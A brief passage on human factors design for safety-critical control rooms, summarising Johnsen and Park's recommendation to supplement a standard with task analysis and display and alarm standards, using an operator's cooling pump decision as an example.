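Johnsen and Park see the standard's weakness as its seldom identifying practical techniques. They recommend supplementing it with an analysis of safety-critical tasks and with the display and alarm standards. For the cooling pump, designers would list each decision the operator must make, the information it requires and the time available. They might find that the operator needs to know the standby pump's condition before reading the assistant's explanation of the fault, and put the pump's condition first on the screen.
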